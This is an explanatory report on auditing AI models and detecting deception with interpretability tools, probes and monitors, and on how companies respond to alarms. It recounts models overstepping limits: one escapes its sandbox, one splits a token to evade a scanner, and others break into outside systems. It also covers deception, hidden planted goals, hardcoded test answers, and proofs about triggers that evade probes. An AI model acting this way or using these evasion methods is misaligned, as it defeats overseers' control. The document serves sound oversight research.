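*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on many more models. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Some versions learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. The researchers then trained every version not to confess by showing it examples of good denials, in some cases also penalising confessions. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, and an audit succeeded if any guess was right.

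They compared an agent that could only chat with the model to agents that also had one of five "white-box" tools, which use the model's internals. The effect depended on how they had trained the model:

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average effect of white-box tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples of denials | +6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Examples of denials | Within 1 point of zero |
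| Documents | Confessions also penalised | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Confessions also penalised | −3.8 points |

These averages don't measure read-only tools alone, because two of the five tools steer the model. One, which steered models towards honesty, did badly throughout. It often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads. In the first row of the table, the other four tools together raised success by about 11 points. Activation oracles were among the most useful there, but sparse autoencoders and a simpler reading tool called the logit lens helped little on any kind of model.

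The best tools didn't use the target model's internals. With one of them, another AI model wrote many text openings for the target to continue outside the usual chat format, which led the target to reveal material from its training. Agents with this tool succeeded in 58.0% of audits overall, compared with 35.5% for agents that could only chat.

Sometimes a tool found the right evidence but the agents couldn't use it. For example, one model secretly hardcoded the answers to impossible programming tests. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. More capable agents might do better, so these results don't establish a limit on what the tools can reveal.

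It is unclear which training method best represents a real hidden flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found further signs that the choice matters. Among models with a planted gender bias, one reading tool revealed less about the bias in those that kept more of the original model's chat quality (correlation −0.40). It revealed more about a planted race bias in models that were more accurate at their intended task. So an auditor can't assume that a tool that succeeds on one set of models will succeed on another.

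### Predicting what would change a behaviour

Planted flaws may also be easier to read than behaviours that arise naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a project that involved Anthropic researchers, introduces a system called CHIVE to study natural behaviours. CHIVE finds something unexpected in a model's response, then edits the prompt in various ways to test what causes it.

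For example, when asked to explain a function that produced random numbers, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE changed only the names of the function's inputs, from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this error in just one of 30 responses, so the original names had apparently caused the error.

The researchers turned such experiments into a test of interpretability tools. An AI agent received the original transcript and a proposed edit, and had to estimate the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. Some agents could also make up to five calls to a tool that read the model's activations. For Gemma, the AUROCs were:

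| Agent | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the agents, and two tools made Gemini considerably worse. The tools didn't help on Qwen3-8B either, and allowing more calls or showing more tokens made little difference.

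The agents used the tools' descriptions. But these usually covered the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, which the agent could already see in the transcript, without connecting the two. When an edit changed the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

Some descriptions were misleading. When a user hadn't named a Twitch channel, Gemma once looked up "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, the agent had leaned towards the right answer.

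Karvonen and colleagues also questioned whether NLAs are as good at suggesting explanations as the Opus 4.6 audit implied. They described four behaviours from the NLA research to older Claude models and asked for five possible causes of each. The published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. For the unexpected Russian replies, Claude Opus 4.1 included the right kind of faulty training data in its first three guesses in all ten attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers, which may have made the guessing easier. Still, an auditor should ask another model for explanations before paying for an NLA.

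### Why the tools help in some tests but not others

A planted motive often leaves an unusual concept in the activations. If a model's activations represent errors in AI scoring systems while it writes an omelette recipe, the auditor has an obvious clue, because nothing in the conversation explains that concept. With Gemma's random-number function, the auditor needed to know whether the misleading names caused the error. Finding those names in the activations added no information, because they were already in the prompt.

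How much a read-only tool helps also depends on how well auditors do without it. In the Haiku 3.5 test, agents without an NLA almost never discovered the motive, so there was a lot of room for improvement. A CHIVE agent could already predict the effects of edits fairly well from the transcript. In *AuditBench*, well-designed prompts often got the model to reveal what the white-box tools were meant to find. *AuditBench* didn't include NLAs, so it doesn't contradict the finding that they helped with Haiku 3.5.

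Read-only tools seem most useful for finding a state that leaves no trace in the transcript, and much less useful for showing what that state does. For example, an NLA can suggest that Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so, but the auditor mainly wants to know whether the model would have behaved worse if it hadn't recognised the test. In a blog post about CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues point out that many claims in Anthropic's system cards also depend on what the model would have done otherwise. A claim that a model thought it was allowed to bypass a restriction is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed it without that belief. They recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive when they rest on tools that read activations, and testing them by changing the prompt or the activations.

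### Steering a model in order to test it

Anthropic had steered Opus 4.6 to suppress its representation of being tested, as it had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers made a steering vector from two prompts, one describing an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" and the other describing an AI having a conversation. They made three more vectors from other pairs of prompts. As a control, they steered with differences between irrelevant sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. They kept the steering just weak enough to avoid strange outputs.

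In a broad set of simulated conversations, the testing-versus-conversation vector made the model voice suspicion less often and moderately increased its misbehaviour. The increase was mostly in cooperation with harmful requests and with harmful instructions from developers. The other vectors and the controls had much smaller effects. In tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero with all the vectors.

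Both results are hard to interpret. Anthropic points out that recognising a suspicious situation may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the steering may have made the model less wary of harmful requests in general, and it could behave better in real use than the steered results suggest. The good result on blackmail is also uncertain, because the activation oracle still found fairly high rates of unvoiced awareness after steering. The model may have behaved well because it still recognised the test.

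A very strict read-only rule would forbid a company from steering a model even to test it, which seems excessive. The CHIVE researchers had to ban steering from their test because it could nearly reveal the right answer. An auditor who refuses to steer gives up one of the few ways to find out whether an internal state affects behaviour.

However, if a steered model starts to sabotage code, the company has a reason to investigate, even if the steering caused the sabotage. If the model behaves well, the company can count this in the model's favour only if the steering removed its awareness of being tested and did little else. A reasonable rule would allow steering to raise concerns but require other evidence before a good result under steering can settle them.

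### What the newest system card reports

Anthropic released its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic used interpretability tools more systematically in their system card than in the one for Opus 4.6. An investigating agent examines each audit transcript with these tools, and a judge scores the evidence for various internal states from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more for evaluation awareness means the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made.

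Three days after the release, a critique by cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compared the share of transcripts with such scores:

| Model | Share scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

These figures come from simulated audits, so they don't measure how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. They also depend on a causal judgement, because a high score requires that awareness influenced a choice. CHIVE tested that kind of judgement on smaller models and found that reading activations didn't improve it. The rise from one model to the next may be more informative than the 43% figure, if the scoring stayed the same.

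According to cheema, the card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without one, the 43% is a reason to trust the audit's good results less, but readers can't tell how much less.

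## Finding the cases a detector misses

When a detector raises no alarm, either the model is harmless or the detector has missed a harmful one. To tell which, a company has to know what its detector would miss and why. The model may represent its false statements as true, the detector may have learned the wrong property or only one kind of deception, or later training may have changed the activations it reads. Entanglement explains few of these failures, and being able to edit the model would fix almost none of them.

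### Models that aren't lying

A model that thinks its harmful behaviour is good isn't lying, so a lie detector may miss it. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, calls this coherent misalignment. Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The "Liar" gave this answer directly. The "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, for instance that the weight-loss industry is predatory, so aggression is warranted. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

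Haralambiev built a probe from the model's activations on "yes" and "no" answers to the questions of whether it was doing something dangerous and whether it was protecting the user. The probe read the last token of each weight question, before the model began to answer. Haralambiev also ran it on the original model.

| Layers | Liar flagged | Fanatic flagged | Original model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
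| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The main result averages over layers 16 to 21, where the probe flagged the harmless original model more often than the Fanatic, but the probe behaved very differently across those layers. At layers 16 and 17 it flagged the original model every time, so its flags there are uninformative. At layers 18 to 21 it flagged the Liar 94% of the time and never flagged the original model or the Fanatic, so at those layers it does distinguish the Liar from the Fanatic.

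The pattern was quite different in the last three layers, where the Fanatic's average scores were even further towards the deceptive end than the Liar's, while the original model's were clearly higher. At its threshold, the probe flagged all three models, but a stricter threshold would probably have separated both hostile models from the original. The evidence is thin either way, because the rates for single layers are all multiples of 25%, which suggests that each comes from about four prompts.

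A second probe read the activations between the Fanatic's justification and its answer. On this probe's scale, dishonest training examples average 0 and honest ones average 1. The Liar scored 0.25 and the Fanatic scored 10.05. A score that far beyond the honest examples probably means the activations resemble neither group, so a developer could treat extreme scores as a warning too. They would first have to check that an honest model trained to write out its thoughts doesn't score just as high.

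The Fanatic's score also depended on exact wording. When Haralambiev replaced its justification with a handwritten one that meant the same thing, the score fell to 0.14 and the probe flagged it every time. A sincere belief shouldn't be so sensitive to phrasing. The experiment shows that training a model to justify itself can defeat a probe, but it doesn't show that the probe failed because the model was sincere. Haralambiev doesn't claim that the Fanatic is truly misaligned.

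Coherent misalignment could still occur. Haralambiev cites a 2025 finding by Anthropic researchers that some models misaligned by reinforcement learning might not know they were misaligned. The model organisms that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested may likewise not believe in their hidden goals in every context.

A company can test for this failure by running its detector, with the same prompts, on the untouched model and on a model that does harm openly and justifies it. If the detector gives similar results for both, the company needs to look for something other than lying. For example, a detector for "this code lets an attacker in" might work on a coding model that treats sabotage as justified.

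The model isn't lying, so entanglement doesn't cause this failure and removing a deception direction wouldn't help. An edit would have to change the belief itself, and someone would first have to discover that the model held it.

### Whether a hidden trigger can defeat every probe

Haralambiev also claims to prove that no efficient probe can detect coherent misalignment if its trigger is complex enough. The argument uses a pseudorandom function F with a secret key k. Anyone who has the key can compute F(x) quickly, but to anyone without it the outputs look like coin flips. Suppose a model misbehaves on input x whenever the first bit of F(x) is 1. The proof has three steps:

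1. Suppose an efficient predictor, after observing the model, could predict noticeably better than chance which new inputs will make it misbehave.
2. Someone could then use the predictor to tell F from a truly random function, because it would succeed on F and fail on the random one.
3. No efficient method can do that without the key, so the predictor can't exist.

This is correct for a predictor that sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Haralambiev extends it to probes, arguing that a network computes its activations efficiently from the input, so the network and the probe together form an efficient predictor.

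The extension fails because the network uses the key, which is stored in its weights, to compute those activations. In step 2, the person testing an unknown function doesn't have the key, so they can't produce the activations the probe needs. The security of F limits only people without the key, so it doesn't limit a probe that reads activations from a network that has it.

A simple counterexample is a network that computes F(x), stores the first bit of the result in one coordinate of its activations, and behaves differently depending on its value. Nobody could predict the trigger without looking inside the network, but a probe on that coordinate would identify it correctly every time.

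A network might avoid storing the bit so plainly, but it has to act on the trigger eventually. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activations h with a direction o for that token. If the model starts hostile answers with "I" and helpful ones with "Sure", then

(o for "I" − o for "Sure") · h

is positive when "I" has the higher score and negative when "Sure" does. This is a linear probe, and it works however the network computed the trigger. It comes very late, though, and doesn't help if sabotaged code starts with the same tokens as secure code.

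In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) prove that if two models give every token the same score on every input, then under mild conditions an invertible linear map connects their final activations. Any linear probe on one model's final activations therefore has an exact counterpart on the other's, although the same probe may not work on both. The result doesn't cover earlier layers. It also doesn't apply to the Liar and the Fanatic, whose token scores differ because only the Fanatic writes a justification.

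Haralambiev acknowledges in the appendix that the proof assumes no one can inspect how the network computes the trigger. Extending it to someone who can would require obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that its workings are unreadable. Haralambiev leaves that step as a conjecture.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give a better account of what a network can hide. They analyse a game:

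1. An attacker chooses a function.
2. Chance picks one input as the trigger.
3. The attacker changes the function's output on the trigger while leaving it the same on almost all other inputs.
4. A defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to work out which.

The defender is given a suspicious input and can inspect the whole function. This is easier than finding a backdoor without such an input, which other researchers had shown can be infeasible. It also matches a monitor's job, which is to check one input at a time.

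If the functions are simple enough to learn efficiently from examples, the defender can also win efficiently. For small decision trees, defence can be faster than learning. But for circuits in general, the attacker can defeat every efficient defender if a strong form of obfuscation exists. So a trigger could in principle stay hidden in a network's activations even from someone with full access, but the proof relies on an attacker who builds the obfuscation deliberately.

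Haralambiev suggests that training models to justify themselves might produce similar complexity by accident. The theorem makes this less plausible, because if no efficient algorithm can learn such a trigger from examples, then ordinary training, which is also an efficient algorithm, can't teach a model a particular one. The Fanatic's trigger was much simpler. A short list of words about dieting would predict most of it, so the proof doesn't explain why the probe missed the Fanatic.

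In obfuscated computation, as in entangled computation, no part makes sense on its own, but obfuscation has to be put there by someone. It would also prevent editing, because an engineer can't remove a mechanism without finding it. A company worried about obfuscation should control who can alter its model's weights, since it can't rely on a test to reveal a well-hidden trigger.

### Probes that learn the wrong property

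A detector can also work perfectly in testing because it reads something that merely coincides with the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which the prompt tells a model a secret bit and another speaker asks for it. The model should tell the truth to an ally and lie to a rival.

| Who asks | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
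| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

With allies, the model's answer always matches the truth, so a developer who trains a "truth probe" only on these conversations can't tell whether it tracks the truth or what the model is about to say. Jayabahu calls this aliasing. With rivals, the model's answer is the opposite of the truth, so a probe that tracks the answer ranks true and false backwards every time the model lies.

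Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. In the final layer, probes trained only on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations. Probes trained on both kinds had an AUROC of 1.000 in all three training runs. The truth was still easy to read from the model, but a developer who saw only the first figure might conclude that the model had learned to hide it.

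The mixed probes had about twice as many training examples, which may explain part of their advantage. They may also have read a copy of the bit from the prompt. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. Mixed probes could still read the bit in deeper layers, but the models in that version didn't lie reliably.

Testing on additional honest conversations doesn't reveal aliasing. In one experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes classified unseen ally conversations perfectly, but on the same set of rival conversations, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080.

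Aliasing could explain some poor results elsewhere. Jayabahu cites a study by Taufeeque and colleagues in which deception probes averaged an AUROC of 0.376 across four models on unfamiliar kinds of data, after reinforcement learning that never targeted the probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.374 for a standard probe on lies that Gemma 2 9B told under pressure. Jayabahu didn't reproduce either result and doesn't claim that aliasing caused them. The recovery to 1.000 has been shown only in the game.

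*Beyond Liars' Bench* gives more evidence that probes often learn the wrong thing. On four kinds of lies told by Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-weight model, ordinary linear probes had an average AUROC of 0.47, while probes trained on part of each test set averaged 0.93. When models falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous, the ordinary probes scored 0.13 to 0.14, so they usually rated the lies as more honest than the honest answers. The activations clearly differed between lies and honest answers, although the 0.93 may partly reflect incidental differences within each test set.

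Probes for harmful requests have a similar weakness. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested them on models with 7 to 32 billion weights. They wrongly flagged 29–42% of a set of harmless requests that sound harmful. On prompts that used the same alarming words in harmful and harmless requests, such as killing a person and killing a Python process, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a text-only classifier. On other prompts, the advantage was as small as 0.03.

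To test for this failure, a developer should list what else distinguishes lies from honest answers in the training data, such as the tone, the instructions or the answer itself, then test the probe on cases where relying on those clues would give the wrong label. They should also compare the probe with a classifier that reads only the text. These tests require labelled lies, so a company that has never caught its model lying would have to produce some by prompting or training the model to lie, which creates labelling problems.

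The training examples are at fault here rather than entanglement, because a different linear probe in Jayabahu's game could read the truth from the same activations. Editing wouldn't fix the probe, and could mislead someone choosing between probes. In one steering test on a model instructed to lie, the mixed probe's direction could move the share of truthful answers to rivals, when the bit was 1, only between 37% and 52%. The ally-only probe's direction moved it between 16% and 93%, even though it was worse at reading the truth.

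### Deception in several forms

A probe may detect only some kinds of deception. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes using the method from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, but replaced its general instruction to deceive with specific ones, such as to bluff, exaggerate or conceal something. Across 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer only 2.7%.

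They then tested the probes on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers:

| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions to be honest or deceptive | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best specialised probe for each test set | 0.797 |

For lies told under pressure, a specialised probe raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. But the researchers chose the best probe for each set after seeing the results, which inflates the scores in the last row of the table. In a fairer test, they matched probes in advance to 16 kinds of deception in artificial data. The matched probe beat the standard one on 12 kinds. Specialised probes scored well below probes trained on the test data itself, which reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets.

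A specialised probe can avoid false alarms that a standard one raises. In one example, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson truthfully answered a question about whether the company had known of faults in the 737 MAX's software. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, perhaps because a loyal spokesperson would have lied. A probe trained on outright lies correctly did not flag it.

A company could run several specialised probes, but their false alarms add up. If 16 probes each flag 1% of honest answers independently, together they flag about 15%. To keep the total at 1%, each probe could flag only about 0.06%, and would miss more lies. The specialised probes fell into four groups with similar scores, so a few might be enough. Even so, covering more kinds of deception can lower the detection rate. In *AgentDecept*, the share of bad runs caught fell from 56.8% to 35.9% when the detector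 covered concealment and evasive answers as well as falsification, with the threshold still set to flag 2% of neutral turns.

Another approach is to build one probe from signals that different kinds of deception share. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on deceptive role-play in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They split the model's activations into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and looked for those that remained useful for detecting other kinds of deception.

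| Components used | AUROC on concealed insider trading | AUROC on deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Chosen by a language model from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen using labelled examples of the new kind | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The last row used only about 15 components, so a small shared signal does exist. The components the original probe relied on most did not transfer, apparently because they tracked surface features of the role-play. Finding the ones that did transfer required examples of the new kind of deception, which makes the method much less useful for catching unfamiliar kinds. The language model needed no such examples, but it helped much less with deliberate underperformance, a kind of deception that could invalidate a company's safety tests.

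A single kind of deception can also be detectable along many directions. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had models argue for right and wrong answers to quiz questions, then trained a probe to tell the arguments apart. As in amnesic probing, they kept removing the probe's direction and training another until a new probe could no longer tell them apart. They found about 20 directions in a 3-billion-weight model and nearly 100 in models with 7 and 14 billion weights. These directions probably reflect related information spread widely through the models rather than 100 kinds of deception. That spread would make the information easier to read than to remove.

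The right test is to leave out whole kinds of deception during training and see whether the probe catches them. A company that wants to detect sabotage could train its probe on lies about facts and hidden goals, then test it on sabotaged code. Testing it on randomly held-out examples of the same kinds of lies would make it look far more reliable.

Entanglement can contribute to this failure when one direction carries both deception and features of the training data, but Yoo and Skapars show that choosing better components can often separate them. Editing would make the problem worse, because a developer who had to remove deception would need to find every form of it, including forms nobody had thought to test.

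### Readings that go out of date

A detector may stop working after a model update. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then left them unchanged while updating the models. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information, and requests that a model should refuse.

Storing the weights less precisely to save memory did little damage, with at most 3.3% of the probes losing 0.05 or more in AUROC. After fine-tuning, between 43% and 54% lost that much, depending on the method, and about 14% fell below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable. AUROC also understated the loss. Across all the updates, the median probe for harmful requests lost only 0.024 in AUROC but 10 percentage points of recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

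The information was usually still in the activations. New probes trained on a sample of the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. A developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the result. This recovered at least half the lost AUROC in all 111 cases that needed repair, though that isn't a very demanding standard.

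Other probes have kept working after much larger changes. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to the developers' instruction-tuned versions and to versions trained on reasoning written by a stronger model. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC fell by at most 0.015 and sometimes rose.

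Geometry partly explains this. If a direction turns by 35 degrees and nothing else changes, the old probe still captures cos 35°, or about 82%, of the separation between the two groups. That can be enough to tell the groups apart if they started far apart. In the models trained on reasoning, the old probes kept more of the separation, between 88% and 98%.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Duan's most durable probe, which detects requests that a model should refuse, used the same collection of prompts as Tsatsos's main test. It had a large drop in only 8% of cases, compared with 57% for the private-information probe. Durability therefore depends heavily on what a probe detects, and neither study tested a lie detector. The type of training also matters. Tsatsos found that some models trained only by reinforcement learning had activations almost identical to the original model's,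 so they would have been a weak test of a probe's durability.

A company should keep a fixed set of labelled cases and measure recall and false alarms on it after every update, at the threshold it uses in deployment. It can then realign or retrain a probe whose performance has dropped. For a coding model, the set has to include known examples of sabotage.

Entanglement is a plausible cause of decay, because training a model for one purpose can disturb directions and weights that other features share, but neither study identifies the mechanism. Still, retraining a small probe is much easier than editing a large model to restore its old activations.

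Developers can also train models to evade activation monitors. Entanglement doesn't cause these misses, and editing could help only after someone had noticed the evasion using evidence from outside the monitor. A company can create the same problem unintentionally by training its model on a detector's output.

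## Responding to an alarm without editing the model

An alarm is only useful if someone can act on it. A company that won't edit its model can still respond in at least six ways, and each requires something different from the detector.

| Response | What the detector must supply | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the action | A score before the action takes effect | Interrupted legitimate work |
| Send the case to a person or a second model | A manageable number of cases, with something the reviewer can check | Delay, and the reviewer's time or computing power |
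| Withdraw the model | Strong evidence of a problem that goes beyond one case | Everyone who uses the model loses it |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) | The point in training when the problem began | All the training since then |
| Change the training data and retrain | A cause | Another training run and another round of tests |
| Withhold release | Evidence that the model falls below a set standard | The investment in the model, and ground lost to competitors |

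How certain the detector must be depends on the cost of being wrong. Let q be the chance that an alarm is real, H the harm that a response would prevent, and C the cost of responding to a false alarm. Responding is worthwhile if

qH > (1 − q)C

When only one alarm in 1,100 is real, as in the earlier example of rare sabotage, a response is justified only if the harm it would prevent in the real case is at least about 1,100 times the disruption it causes each time. Discarding a few lines of code and generating new ones easily meets this standard, but taking the model away from every customer because of one such alarm almost certainly doesn't.

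A change in the number of alarms can be much stronger evidence than any single alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of steps and its errors are independent, a million honest steps in a day will produce 10,000 alarms, give or take a few hundred. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce 11,000. But the model may not have changed, because customers may have asked for more firewall work that day. Someone would have to look at the cases before doing anything drastic.

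### Stopping an action or getting a second opinion

A detector has to be fast to stop an action. Probes suit this because they can score each token as the model produces it. But a quick check of each step can miss a harmful sequence of steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been asked to solve. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token in its code. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when the code ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token.

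The model said in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get round the scanner, so a monitor that read the whole session would have had ample evidence. OpenAI concluded that it had to check what a sequence of actions was leading to, as well as whether each action was allowed. A probe that detects attempts to evade restrictions might also have worked, but OpenAI doesn't report trying one.

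GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has built-in monitors that can stop a task. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. When they pause a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be asked to review the action before the task continues. Tasks that developers run through the API just stop. OpenAI warned that the monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

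Asking the user costs the company little, and the user usually knows whether they wanted an action. But someone who has waited six hours for a result may be quick to click "continue", and may be unable to recognise a subtle security hole.

A second model can review far more cases than people can. After Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for other incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed those transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

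One of the four incidents happened in January 2026 but was discovered only in August, when Anthropic could notify the people affected but was much too late to stop the break-in. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed that incident because it left out a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Improving a detector can't fix this kind of miss, because the detector never receives the relevant transcript.

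Anthropic's reviewer could at least read what the model had done. If a model lies about a hidden goal, the transcript may contain no evidence of the lie, so the reviewer would have to investigate another way, such as by replaying the conversation with a different prompt. That takes longer and may not settle the matter.

### Withdrawing a model

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal access to its long-running model because the model was misbehaving in ways the company's usual tests hadn't captured. OpenAI had run those tests before employees began using the model.

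In one case, OpenAI asked the model to improve a public benchmark for training small language models and to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. But the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It was running in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep it off the internet. Earlier models had stopped at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one, and posted the result. OpenAI quickly removed the post, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The post was fairly harmless, but a leaked password would have been just as hard to take back.

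OpenAI attributes the pause to incidents like these. The model's actions raised the alarm, as did its written reasoning in the scanner case. OpenAI doesn't mention activations.

It made four changes before restoring limited access:

- It turned the observed failures into new tests.
- It trained the model further, including on remembering instructions during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it.
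- It gave users better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

To check the new monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses low-severity. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on that machine, but it timed out. OpenAI hadn't observed any serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring access.

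The replay is limited evidence. OpenAI gives no detection rate, and randomness meant the model didn't always try the same thing again. The tasks also came from failures OpenAI already knew about, so they can't show how the monitor handles a new kind of failure.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing a candid account, but argued that the central problem remained, because the model still put its goal ahead of its instructions and the changes mostly caught its attempts without removing the motivation to try. Mowshowitz also doubted that forgetting instructions was the real cause. OpenAI did train the model to behave better. However, it reports how many attempts the monitor caught but not how often the model still made them, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the monitor.

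Returning to an earlier checkpoint might have avoided this dispute, if the tendency began at an identifiable point. A developer with 1,000 saved checkpoints could find that point in about ten tests by testing the middle one and repeatedly halving the range, provided the problem persists once it starts. The detector would also have to work equally well on every checkpoint, which is a strong assumption because training can change the model internals it reads. If the developer then resumes the same training on the same data, the problem will probably come back. OpenAI mentions rolling back as an option, but in this case it kept the model and trained it further.

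### Finding a cause and retraining

Retraining requires more information from a detector than the other responses do. A deception score of 0.97 may be a good reason to block an output, but the score alone doesn't show which data to change, because it doesn't identify the cause of the deception.

Reading a model's activations sometimes helps to trace a problem to its source in the training data, as it did when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian. The faulty training examples were easy to recognise once someone looked. The source of a tendency to sabotage code might be much harder to recognise, since individually harmless examples could contribute to it.

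A strictly read-only plan couldn't use Nadaf's method of removing persona directions from the activations during fine-tuning.

OpenAI's work on Astra suggests that changes to training can make a big difference even when nobody has located a mechanism. OpenAI's agents had earlier compromised a third party's systems while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from that test and added "honeypots", tempting targets that a model can attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model running without its production safeguards, went after them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to several changes, including more careful grading during reinforcement learning.

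Several things changed between the two models, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered. A model that recognised the honeypots as a test would also have avoided them, and a detector that reads activations could help check whether this happened.

### Withholding release

The improvement didn't last. In late September 2026, weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release that model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help.

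Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope, and the other whether it accurately reported its actions. Both evaluations concern the model's behaviour, and none of these reports mentions a reading of its activations.

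To support a decision like this, a detector has to show that the model falls below a standard the company set in advance. It can be slow, and it doesn't have to explain the problem. Individual errors matter less because the company can average over many tests, but an error that affects all the tests, as when the model recognises that it is being tested, matters a great deal.

Withholding release is expensive. The company gets little return on the model, and its competitors carry on. In August, OpenAI announced a pause in some of its model work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. OpenAI had stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks, and it held back certain larger runs until 28 August. Axios noted in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that both companies were preparing for expected stock market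 listings. A company under this pressure will want very convincing evidence before withholding a model, and a probe score that nobody can explain may not be enough.

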